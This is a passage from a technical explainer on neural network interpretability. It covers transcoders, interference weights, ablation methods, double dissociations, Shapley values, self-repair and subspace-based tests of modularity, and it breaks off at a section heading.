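Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a method that keeps only the most active MLP units for each input and adds a trained linear correction to the output. This method reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original. Without the correction, the units did clearly worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier. Part of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct a layer therefore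 has little effect on the model's predictions.

### Interference weights

Even if every feature were right, some links between them would serve no useful purpose. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. In the earlier example of three quantities in a two-unit layer, the directions are 120 degrees apart. If each feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in its direction, the virtual weight between any two different features is cos 120° = −0.5, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers call such links interference weights.

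*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The root-mean-square cosine between pairs of 100 directions in such a space is at least 0.20, however the network arranges them. When Olah and colleagues trained two such networks, the useful weights were consistently positive in both, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple cutoff could not separate them.

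*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an example in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does raise the score of "utions" when the model runs. The contributions of other routes normally outweigh this, and whenever the weight does affect the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

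One way to screen out such links is to consider how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by

E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zⱼ]

where E is the average over many tokens. This is the average activation of i when j is active, with more weight on tokens where j is strongly active. If i always has an activation of 3 when j is active, the link's score is 3 × Vᵢⱼ. If the two are never active together, the score is zero, however large the virtual weight.

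In the 18-layer model, this made the strongest links to a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. But it can give a high score to a link with a tiny virtual weight just because the two features are often active together. It also discards a feature that keeps another one switched off, since those two are never active together.

Turner and colleagues measured the effects of each link more directly. A link's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. Its *helpfulness* is how much the prediction error rises without it, so it is negative for a harmful link. The link from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN".

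The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights when written out as separate links between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of these raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 nats.

That still leaves about 50 million links to interpret in a one-layer model. In a random sample of links, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, so better screening alone is unlikely to produce a short list. Turner and colleagues suspect that researchers need a better set of features. Tracing one prompt at a time was meant to avoid this problem, because features that are inactive on the prompt drop out of the graph.

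### Testing the links in the original model

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a graph in which a feature for Texas became active before a model answered "Austin".

When researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the graph explains the substitute, but the changed answer comes from the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, explains that tests are run on the original model because the results of perturbing the substitute would agree with the graph by definition.

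For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the feature for a final 6. This suppressed the path for the last digit but left the path for the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the opposite, so the two paths show a double dissociation. The exact answers are harder to explain. 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but then suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91.

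Some of these confirmations are almost automatic. In the example with a virtual weight of 1.5, removing feature i means subtracting 4 × dᵢ from the residual stream. With attention fixed, this lowers the input to feature j by 6 whatever the original model's MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they get such direct effects "for free". The informative test is whether the change in j then affects later features and the answer as the graph predicts, because those effects must pass through the original MLPs.

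They ran this kind of test on 20 prompts, removing every feature in each graph, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph, counting indirect routes, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. The comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show how often the direction of an effect in the graph is correct.

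A broader test perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared all the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders reconstructed the layers more accurately, but their perturbation effects matched the original model's slightly less well.

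The case studies are also more lenient tests than these averages. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed several related features together, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. Success under these conditions is stronger evidence for the broad outline of a pathway than for its individual links.

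The evidence is stronger where a feature corresponds to something in the original network. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 units in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching neuron features in transcoders for that layer, and removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Other features wrote to the same subspace, but none strongly affected the answers.

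## What does switching units off prove, and when does it mislead?

Researchers use decoders, clustering, regressions and transcoders to find candidate units, then usually test them by ablation, which means overriding a unit's activation. If the output changes, the network depended on that unit for that input. But the size of the change depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds, and a loss of accuracy doesn't show what the unit was doing.

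### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, often one that differs from the original in a single respect, as in Huang and Chang's swaps between images with one and two shapes. If the analyst picks the other input at random, researchers call it resample ablation. (An analyst can also ablate a direction instead of a unit, as in the rotated dot network.)

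Setting a unit to zero can mislead when its activation is never near zero. If a unit's activation ranges from 8 to 12, training has adjusted the next layer to that range. Setting the unit to 0 moves it five times as far from the middle of its range as any real input does, so the network may fail only because such a value never occurred in training. Mean ablation avoids the problem for this unit, but not for one that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half, because its average of 5 never occurs. Counterfactual ablation always uses a value that the unit takes on a real input, although the combination with the other units' activations may still be new.

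Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. They use pairs of inputs with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a unit has the activation a on the original input and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its original value and the partner's activation, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's activation.

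If a unit has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of 8/(−2) = −4, which means it reverses the signal that distinguishes the statements and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement the dose is 4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it. Mean ablation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 in both cases, which removes the signal as intended. But if another pair has activations of 6.2 and 5.8, the same average of 4 gives a dose of −10 on the first statement. An analyst who uses zero or mean ablation therefore applies a different dose to each pair without having chosen it.

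### Why one deficit is weak evidence

If an ablation impairs one task and spares another, the spared task may use the same units but withstand damage better. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run, although walking uses the knee too. A double dissociation, in which a second ablation impairs the task that the first one spared and spares the task that the first one impaired, is the stronger test because it rules out this explanation.

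A double dissociation must be a real crossover, however. Bullinaria warns in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that different amounts of damage to one shared resource can imitate a double dissociation. For example, mild damage might leave accuracy at 60 per cent on task A and 90 per cent on task B, while severe damage leaves 40 per cent on A and 10 per cent on B. The first network is worse at A than at B, and the second is worse at B than at A. But the first network is better than the second at both tasks, so both results could come from damage to a single resource that the two tasks depend on in different ways. To exclude this, one lesion must do more damage to A than the other lesion does, and less damage to B.

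### Can a network without modules produce a double dissociation?

Psychologists had long treated double dissociations in patients with brain damage as evidence of separate modules, and since the 1990s they have argued about whether that inference holds. One patient could read 55 per cent of abstract words but 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced this contrast in a network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning.

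The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden layers of ten units between them. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped them settle into the correct pattern. After the network had learned 40 words, cutting connections from the letters to the hidden layer mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. Plaut concluded that the network's functional specialisation didn't correspond to separate components.

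Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the disagreement is about the word "module". Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. If a module is a part you can damage without affecting other functions, neither the clean-up units nor the direct connections qualify, because both kinds of word use both. A double dissociation in which both abilities suffer, but unequally, shows that they rely on the damaged parts to different degrees.

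Chance can also produce opposite deficits. Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's test in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Removing connections from letters to meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had the opposite deficit. They call this a double dissociation without modularity, because both deficits came from damaging the same set of connections. Removing connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more, so the two sets of connections were partly specialised even in this simple network.

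*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such reversals in a network with a single mechanism are the tails of a bell curve. If random lesions impair abstract words by 5 percentage points more than concrete ones on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31 per cent of lesions will show the opposite. A researcher who reports one lesion with each result has a double dissociation, but can't infer anything about the network's structure from it. Plaut had raised a similar concern about studies of single patients. In an artificial network, researchers can avoid this problem by making many lesions of equal size at each location and comparing the averages.

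Network size matters too. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. This made 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9 per cent of regular patterns and 50 per cent of exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50 per cent of regular patterns and 25 per cent of exceptions. The network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but single units had a large influence, so Bullinaria and Chater did not regard it as fully distributed.

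A 1995 follow-up used larger networks. According to Bullinaria, the double dissociations always turned into single ones as the networks became more distributed, and the exceptions failed first. This happens because regular patterns reinforce one another during training, so the signals reaching their output units end up further from the threshold for a correct answer than those for exceptions.

Suppose a pattern fails when its signal falls below a threshold of 2.2, and the total signal is 10 for a regular pattern and 4 for an exception. If hundreds of hidden units each supply a little of the signal, removing a random half of them roughly halves both totals, to 5 and 2, and only the exception fails. A random lesion is very unlikely to make only the regular pattern fail. In a small network, however, one unit might supply 8 of the regular pattern's 10 and none of the exception's 4. Removing that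 unit leaves 2 and 4, so only the regular pattern fails. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding such effects can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

Müller cited neural networks as fully distributed systems that produce double dissociations. *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, by Bullinaria and Chater, disputed this claim. Bullinaria later described an exception, concluding that a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular patterns and rare regular ones. Training on some irregular patterns much more often than on regular ones makes the two kinds about equally robust, and which kind fails first then depends partly on whether the damage removes hidden units or connections.

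Given these results, double dissociation is still useful evidence when the lesions are equal in size, the effects are consistent across many lesions, and the tasks occurred equally often in training. Large language models are big enough to meet Bullinaria's size requirement, and researchers can compare ablations across many tasks (46 in one case), but it is much harder to control how often each task appears in the training data.

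### Lesions in a microprocessor

A double dissociation can also be reliable and still mislead us about what the parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know how every part of the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

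Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialized for a game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which operations they need while starting.

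The lesions correctly identified the transistors that each game needed, but a game does not correspond to one function of the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The same problem arises when an analyst ablates units in a language model and measures the effect on a benchmark of exam questions, because answering one involves many operations that other tasks also need.

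They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one part helps predict the activity of another, using activity averaged within each of five regions of the chip. They correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they wrongly inferred communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

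### When units cover for each other

Ablating units one at a time can miss units that matter, even if every unit is tested. For example, suppose an output is 1 if h1 or h2 is active and 0 otherwise. On an input that activates both, ablating either unit alone has no effect because the other is enough. An analyst who tested each unit separately would conclude that neither contributes, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

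Multiple ablations reveal this but raise the question of how to divide the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does so by adding the units back to a fully ablated network one at a time. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

value of unit i = average over orders of [v(earlier units and i) − v(earlier units)]

Here v is the performance with only the listed units intact. If h1 is restored first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and h2 then adds nothing. In the other order, h2 adds 1 and h1 adds nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

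The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. A unit that never changes the performance gets zero, and two interchangeable units get the same value. But the Shapley value doesn't show how units work together. If the output were 1 only when h1 *and* h2 were active, each unit would add 1 when it joined second and nothing when it joined first, so each would again get 0.5.

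An interaction score can distinguish units that duplicate each other, which score negative, from units that depend on each other, which score positive. The score is the pair's total contribution minus the sum of what each unit contributes when the other is ablated.

| | Output needs h1 or h2 | Output needs h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both units intact | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one unit intact | 1 | 0 |
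| Output with both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating one unit of the intact pair | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction score | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

### Two lesions that do less harm than one

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen its connections as well as their weights, producing a network of only 19 units. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated every unit and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

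Of the single ablations, removing the connection from output unit 0 back to itself did the most damage. But removing unit 0 together with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

Unit 0 stood for the choice to do nothing. Input −4 excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Removing the self-connection made unit 0 too active, and the player froze. When the connection from input −4 was also removed, nothing excited unit 0 and the network played normally. Neurologists have seen similar cases, in which a second brain lesion partly restores a function lost to the first.

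A simplified version shows how the Shapley value handles this. Let the performance be 0 if the exciting connection is intact and the inhibiting one is missing, and 1 in the other three cases. The inhibiting connection adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The exciting connection lowers the performance by 1 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its value is −0.5. In the real network, the estimated values had the same signs, even though ablating the exciting connection alone had barely changed the performance.

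Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that double dissociation wouldn't have solved this problem, because it also relies on separate lesions in an otherwise intact network. Measuring how ablations changed the correlations between units didn't help either. The ablations that most disturbed these correlations also tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values had no such relationship with the correlations, so this evidence could misleadingly support the ranking from single ablations.

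Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the Shapley ranking as more accurate. It led them to an important connection that single ablations had missed, and they confirmed the mechanism by examining the units' activity. But the two rankings measure different things. A single ablation measures what the intact network loses, whereas a Shapley value averages over networks that lack, on average, half of their other units. Many of these networks may behave in ways the intact network never does.

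The amount of computation required is another obstacle. A network of 19 units has 524,288 possible combinations of intact units, and for a layer of 768 units the number has 232 digits. Sampling makes an estimate possible, but for each sampled order the analyst must still run the network with many different sets of units removed.

### Activity and contribution

A unit's Shapley value can also differ greatly from what its activity suggests. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) first used artificial signals. Each signal's contribution equalled the signal itself when the output was the sum of 30 signals, but became distorted when the output passed that sum through tanh, which compresses large values towards 1 or −1.

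Applying tanh to the sum of two signals shows the distortion. If the first signal is 1 and the second is 0, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the first signal contributes all of it. If both are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each contributes half, or 0.48. The first signal has the same activity in both cases but contributes less in the second.

Fakhar and colleagues then examined a recurrent network of 36 hidden units that predicted a chaotic series of numbers. Its hidden connections had fixed random weights, and training adjusted only the weights to the output. The researchers calculated each unit's Shapley value at every time step, using the output itself as the measure of performance. One unit's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Some units contributed more when they were more active, some contributed less, and others showed no relationship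 between activity and contribution.

The output weights partly explain the mismatch between activity and contribution, since a large weight can turn a tiny activation into a large contribution, as in Sanger's contribution analysis. They can't explain all of it, because weights alone would make each unit's contribution a fixed multiple of its activity. The rest arises because removing a unit changes what the other units do. The network also feeds its output back into the hidden units, so an early change can alter everything that follows. Fakhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a second network, trained to produce waves of a chosen frequency. Both networks were small, but the results are a clear reason not to dismiss units because they are nearly silent.

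### Searching for the connections a function needs

Ablating whole units may be too coarse, because two functions can share a unit while using different connections to it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for the individual weights that each function requires. They left a trained network's weights unchanged and trained a mask, which either keeps a weight or sets it to zero. Each weight starts with a 90 per cent chance of being kept. Training then adjusts the chances to minimise

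error on the chosen task + α × Σ lᵢ

where lᵢ is the log-odds of keeping weight i, and α sets how strongly the method favours removing weights. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose chance is above 50 per cent. The choice is all or nothing because rescaling the weights could change what the network computes.

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialised. When they applied the addition mask to a feedforward network and asked it to multiply, it tended to add.

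Their next task tested whether networks reuse a function. A network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The researchers gave the feedforward network one sum at a time, so it could have used the same set of addition weights for both. The table gives the network's average accuracy. With 100 possible answers, guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

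| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b (%) | Accuracy on c + d (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 |

The network had learned addition twice, in two largely separate sets of weights. This is a double dissociation between two instances of the same function, so an analyst who didn't know the task might conclude that the two sets compute different things. Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in recurrent networks, and concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one class, although researchers generally assume that these networks rely heavily on shared features.

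Redundancy affects masks much as it affects LASSO. If either of two copies of a connection is enough, the penalty favours keeping only one. The inverted mask then removes that copy and leaves the other, so the network can still perform the function and the weights in the mask seem unnecessary. Training a mask also searches a huge number of possible subnetworks, and it may find one that performs the task in a way that the full network does not. Testing the inverted mask helps with this second problem, because a drop in performance shows that the full network needed at least some of the weights in the mask. But the test is hard to interpret when two functions share weights, because it removes the shared weights too.

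### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often change in ways that restore part of the lost output. This effect, called self-repair, further complicates ablation. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) seemed to act as backups when researchers ablated the heads that normally supply a name. The model was not being trained at the time, so it could not have learned to compensate for the ablation.

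Ahmad and colleagues report that Rushing and Nanda, who did the most systematic study of self-repair, had earlier seen the process as noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier component and stop doing so when that component is removed, and another part to the rescaling of activations before the model's output.

Rescaling can partly offset the loss of a component even if no other unit changes its output. For example, a vector that extends 4 in the direction of the right answer and 3 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction has length 5, so dividing by the length leaves 0.8 for the answer. Removing a component that supplied 2 of the 4 shortens the vector to 3.61 and leaves 2/3.61 = 0.55. Dividing by the original length would have left only 0.4.

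Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: the apparent compensation comes from couplings that are already active before any ablation. They tested four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the difference in score between the right and wrong answers. They then applied different doses to the core and measured the contribution E of later components. This is how far the score difference falls when a component takes the activation it has on the partner statement. Their equation is

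E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Components with a negative γ are counterweights, which oppose the core, and those with a positive γ are relays, which pass its signal on.

A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model (λ = 1), and so opposes the right answer. It contributes 1 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0) and 3 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see it switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and might conclude that the ablation had activated a backup. But the counterweight responds to the core by the same rule at every value of λ, whereas a true backup would stay at its usual level until the core's signal fell below some threshold.

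Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that the core could influence, including single neurons and directions written by attention heads. They chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction). The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the equation holds only within the normal range of activations.

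The connection weights partly predicted the strength of the coupling. For each later component, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the component reads. This match had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ, but it did not predict whether γ was positive or negative. An analyst could therefore use the weights to list components that probably respond to the core, but would still need an intervention to tell counterweights from relays. The match predicted a component's effect on the answer in the intact model about as well as it predicted the size of γ, so it isn't specific to the coupling.

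The straight lines are only modest evidence for the theory, because most smooth responses look nearly straight over a short range. Stronger evidence is that the counterweights already opposed the right answer before any ablation, and that there was no sign of a threshold. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on the name task fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights, including supposed backups. This is good evidence against emergency backups in these two tasks, but both have short, fixed answers, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the theory applies to longer text.

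Counterweights can also make an ordinary ablation understate a core's direct contribution. Suppose a core adds 6 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight driven by it subtracts 2, for a total of 4. Ablating the core also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by 4, just as it would if the core had added 4 with no counterweight. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst can repeat the ablation while holding the counterweight at its original activation. In the first case, the score then falls by 6.

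## Can functions be separable when no single unit is specialised?

Ablating units can only reveal modules that consist of units. In the rotated dot network, no choice of units separated the two functions, but removing one direction at a time did. Saha and colleagues used this idea to build a test for larger networks. They first learn the directions, then ablate them and look for a double dissociation.

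### Three levels of modularity

The method multiplies a layer's activation vector h by a square matrix Q to give a vector z = Qh of the same length. Some coordinates of z belong to function A, some to function B, and the rest form a residual that holds everything else in the layer. The three levels differ in the constraints they place on Q.

At the unit level, Q may only reorder the units, so each function needs units of its own. At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the space, which preserves lengths and angles. At the linear level, Q may also stretch the space and change its angles, if the change is reversible and the condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) stays below a limit. The levels are nested, because every reordering counts as a rotation and every rotation is a reversible linear map.

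The linear level covers functions whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the hidden units of the dot network are h1 = a + b and h2 = b, and the outputs compute h1 − h2 and h2. Raising a moves h along (1, 0), while raising b moves it along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. No rotation can put these directions on separate axes, but the linear change of coordinates z1 = h1 − h2 and z2 = h2 can, because z1 equals a and z2 equals b. Setting z1 to zero and converting back gives h = (b, b), so the outputs change from a and b to 0 and b.

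### Learning the map and scoring the result

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear decoders. One must produce the right answers to task A from A's coordinates alone, and the other does the same for task B. This makes each subspace sufficient for its task, but doesn't show that the network needs it. To test that, they run the network on new trials, and at every time step they convert h to z, set one subspace's coordinates to zero, convert back and let the network continue.

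They score the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 from ablating each task's own subspace. C₁ and C₂ are the drops from ablating the other task's subspace. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

One set of networks had to classify moving coloured dots by either motion or colour, depending on a context signal. The table gives average accuracy over ten networks.

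| Ablated part | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the side effects are 2.6 and 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Because guessing would be right half the time, even a perfect separation that reduced each judgement to guessing would score only about 0.37. Ablating the residual impaired both judgements about equally, so the networks also rely on information that belongs to neither subspace alone.

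### Results in recurrent networks

In the main experiment, networks of 256 units learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues first compared two tasks with no computation in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier, and others used tanh. Measured by fractional task variance, 74 per cent of softplus units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units.

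| Level | Softplus, unrelated tasks | Tanh, unrelated tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The unit-level scores for the unrelated tasks come from ranking units by fractional task variance. In the tanh networks, a learned reordering of the units did little better, with an index of 0.08. A rotation raised the index to 0.37, so these networks keep the two tasks partly separate, along directions that combine units used by both tasks.

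Answers within 36 degrees of the target counted as correct, so random answers would be right 20 per cent of the time. The intact networks were right more than 95 per cent of the time, so reducing them to random answers would give an index of 0.75 to 0.80. The softplus networks came close to this, while the tanh networks fell well short. The softplus index dropped slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70, at the linear level even though every rotation was also available there, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best map.

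Saha and colleagues also tested predictive weights directly on the motion and colour networks. They regressed the strength of the motion signal and of the colour signal on the hidden activations, and used each set of coefficients as a direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular and explained 77 and 76 per cent of the variance, but removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The effect of each learned subspace levelled off only at about 15 dimensions, so a single direction probably captured only a small part of what the network used.

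### Images and language: retrieval instead of ablation

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues learned Q without ablation, using inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. For images, they rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. Training moved images of the same scene closer together in the content coordinates and images in the same style closer together in the style coordinates, and it pushed other images apart.

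They scored the subspaces by nearest-neighbour retrieval. The test set had 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, so every image shared its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, they found the 99 nearest images in each subspace. The style score is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content score is the share of neighbours with the same scene in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A score of 1 means no separation.

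For language, the two properties were grammatical structure and meaning. Here the score is the difference in retrieval accuracy between the intended subspace and the other one, divided by the intended subspace's accuracy. A score of 0 means no separation, and the maximum is 1. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image model, and Pythia 410M, a language model.

| Level | Style | Content | Grammar | Meaning |
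|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Saha and colleagues attribute these language results to GPT-2 XL in the text but to Pythia 410M in the caption. The caption is right, because the same numbers appear under Pythia 410M in the full results. GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern, scoring 0 for both properties at the unit level, and 0.95 and 0.79 with a linear map. ResNets were the main exception among the image models. In ResNet-50, both scores were only 1.17 even with a linear map.

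These results show that a layer holds two kinds of information in separable form. The paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but they don't show that the model's functions are separable, because retrieval, like decoding, can't show that the model uses the information. Saha and colleagues suggest the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

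### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map of a 256-unit layer has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so the search might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. To check for this, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps for each motion and colour network. These stretched by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. Their average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the image model, shuffling the content and style labels brought the scores to about chance. The method also failed to separate an image's content from the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit.

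These controls show that an arbitrary map or arbitrary labels won't do. They leave open a subtler possibility, in which a map trained on the right labels separates two tasks that share all their machinery. For example, suppose h1 holds s, the answer to whichever task is running, and the output copies h1. Let h2 be 1 during task A and 0 otherwise, and let h3 be 1 during task B and 0 otherwise. A linear map can define

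z1 = h2, z2 = h3 and z3 = h1 − h2 − h3

Converting back gives h1 = z1 + z2 + z3. Setting z1 to zero therefore changes the output to s − 1 during task A and leaves it at s during task B. Setting z2 to zero does the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation, although the answers to both tasks come from the same unit.

The networks trained on 11 tasks receive a signal for the current task, so a search could exploit it in this way. One safeguard is the training objective, which requires each subspace to contain the answers to its task, whereas z1 in the example contains only the task signal. Pairs of related tasks provide better evidence that the signal alone is not enough to separate tasks. When one task was the other with an added delay, the highest index was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. When the tasks shared their core computation but one also required ignoring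 some stimuli, the figures were 0.048 and 0.002. Each of these tasks has its own signal, so these pairs should also have separated if the signal were enough.

The motion and colour result is less certain because only the linear level separated the two functions, the hidden activations encode the context almost perfectly, and there was no related pair for comparison.

The linear-map scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results over all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits tried. During training, the researchers kept the version of Q that produced the largest selective losses on a proxy for the index. But the related pairs had the same advantages and still scored close to zero.

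Ablating part of z by setting it to zero can change h by at most the map's condition number times the length of h. A rotation has a condition number of 1, so the change is never longer than h itself. Some of the maps for the image model had condition numbers of around 10,000, so this bound would barely limit the change if someone used them for ablation.

### The subspace-patching illusion

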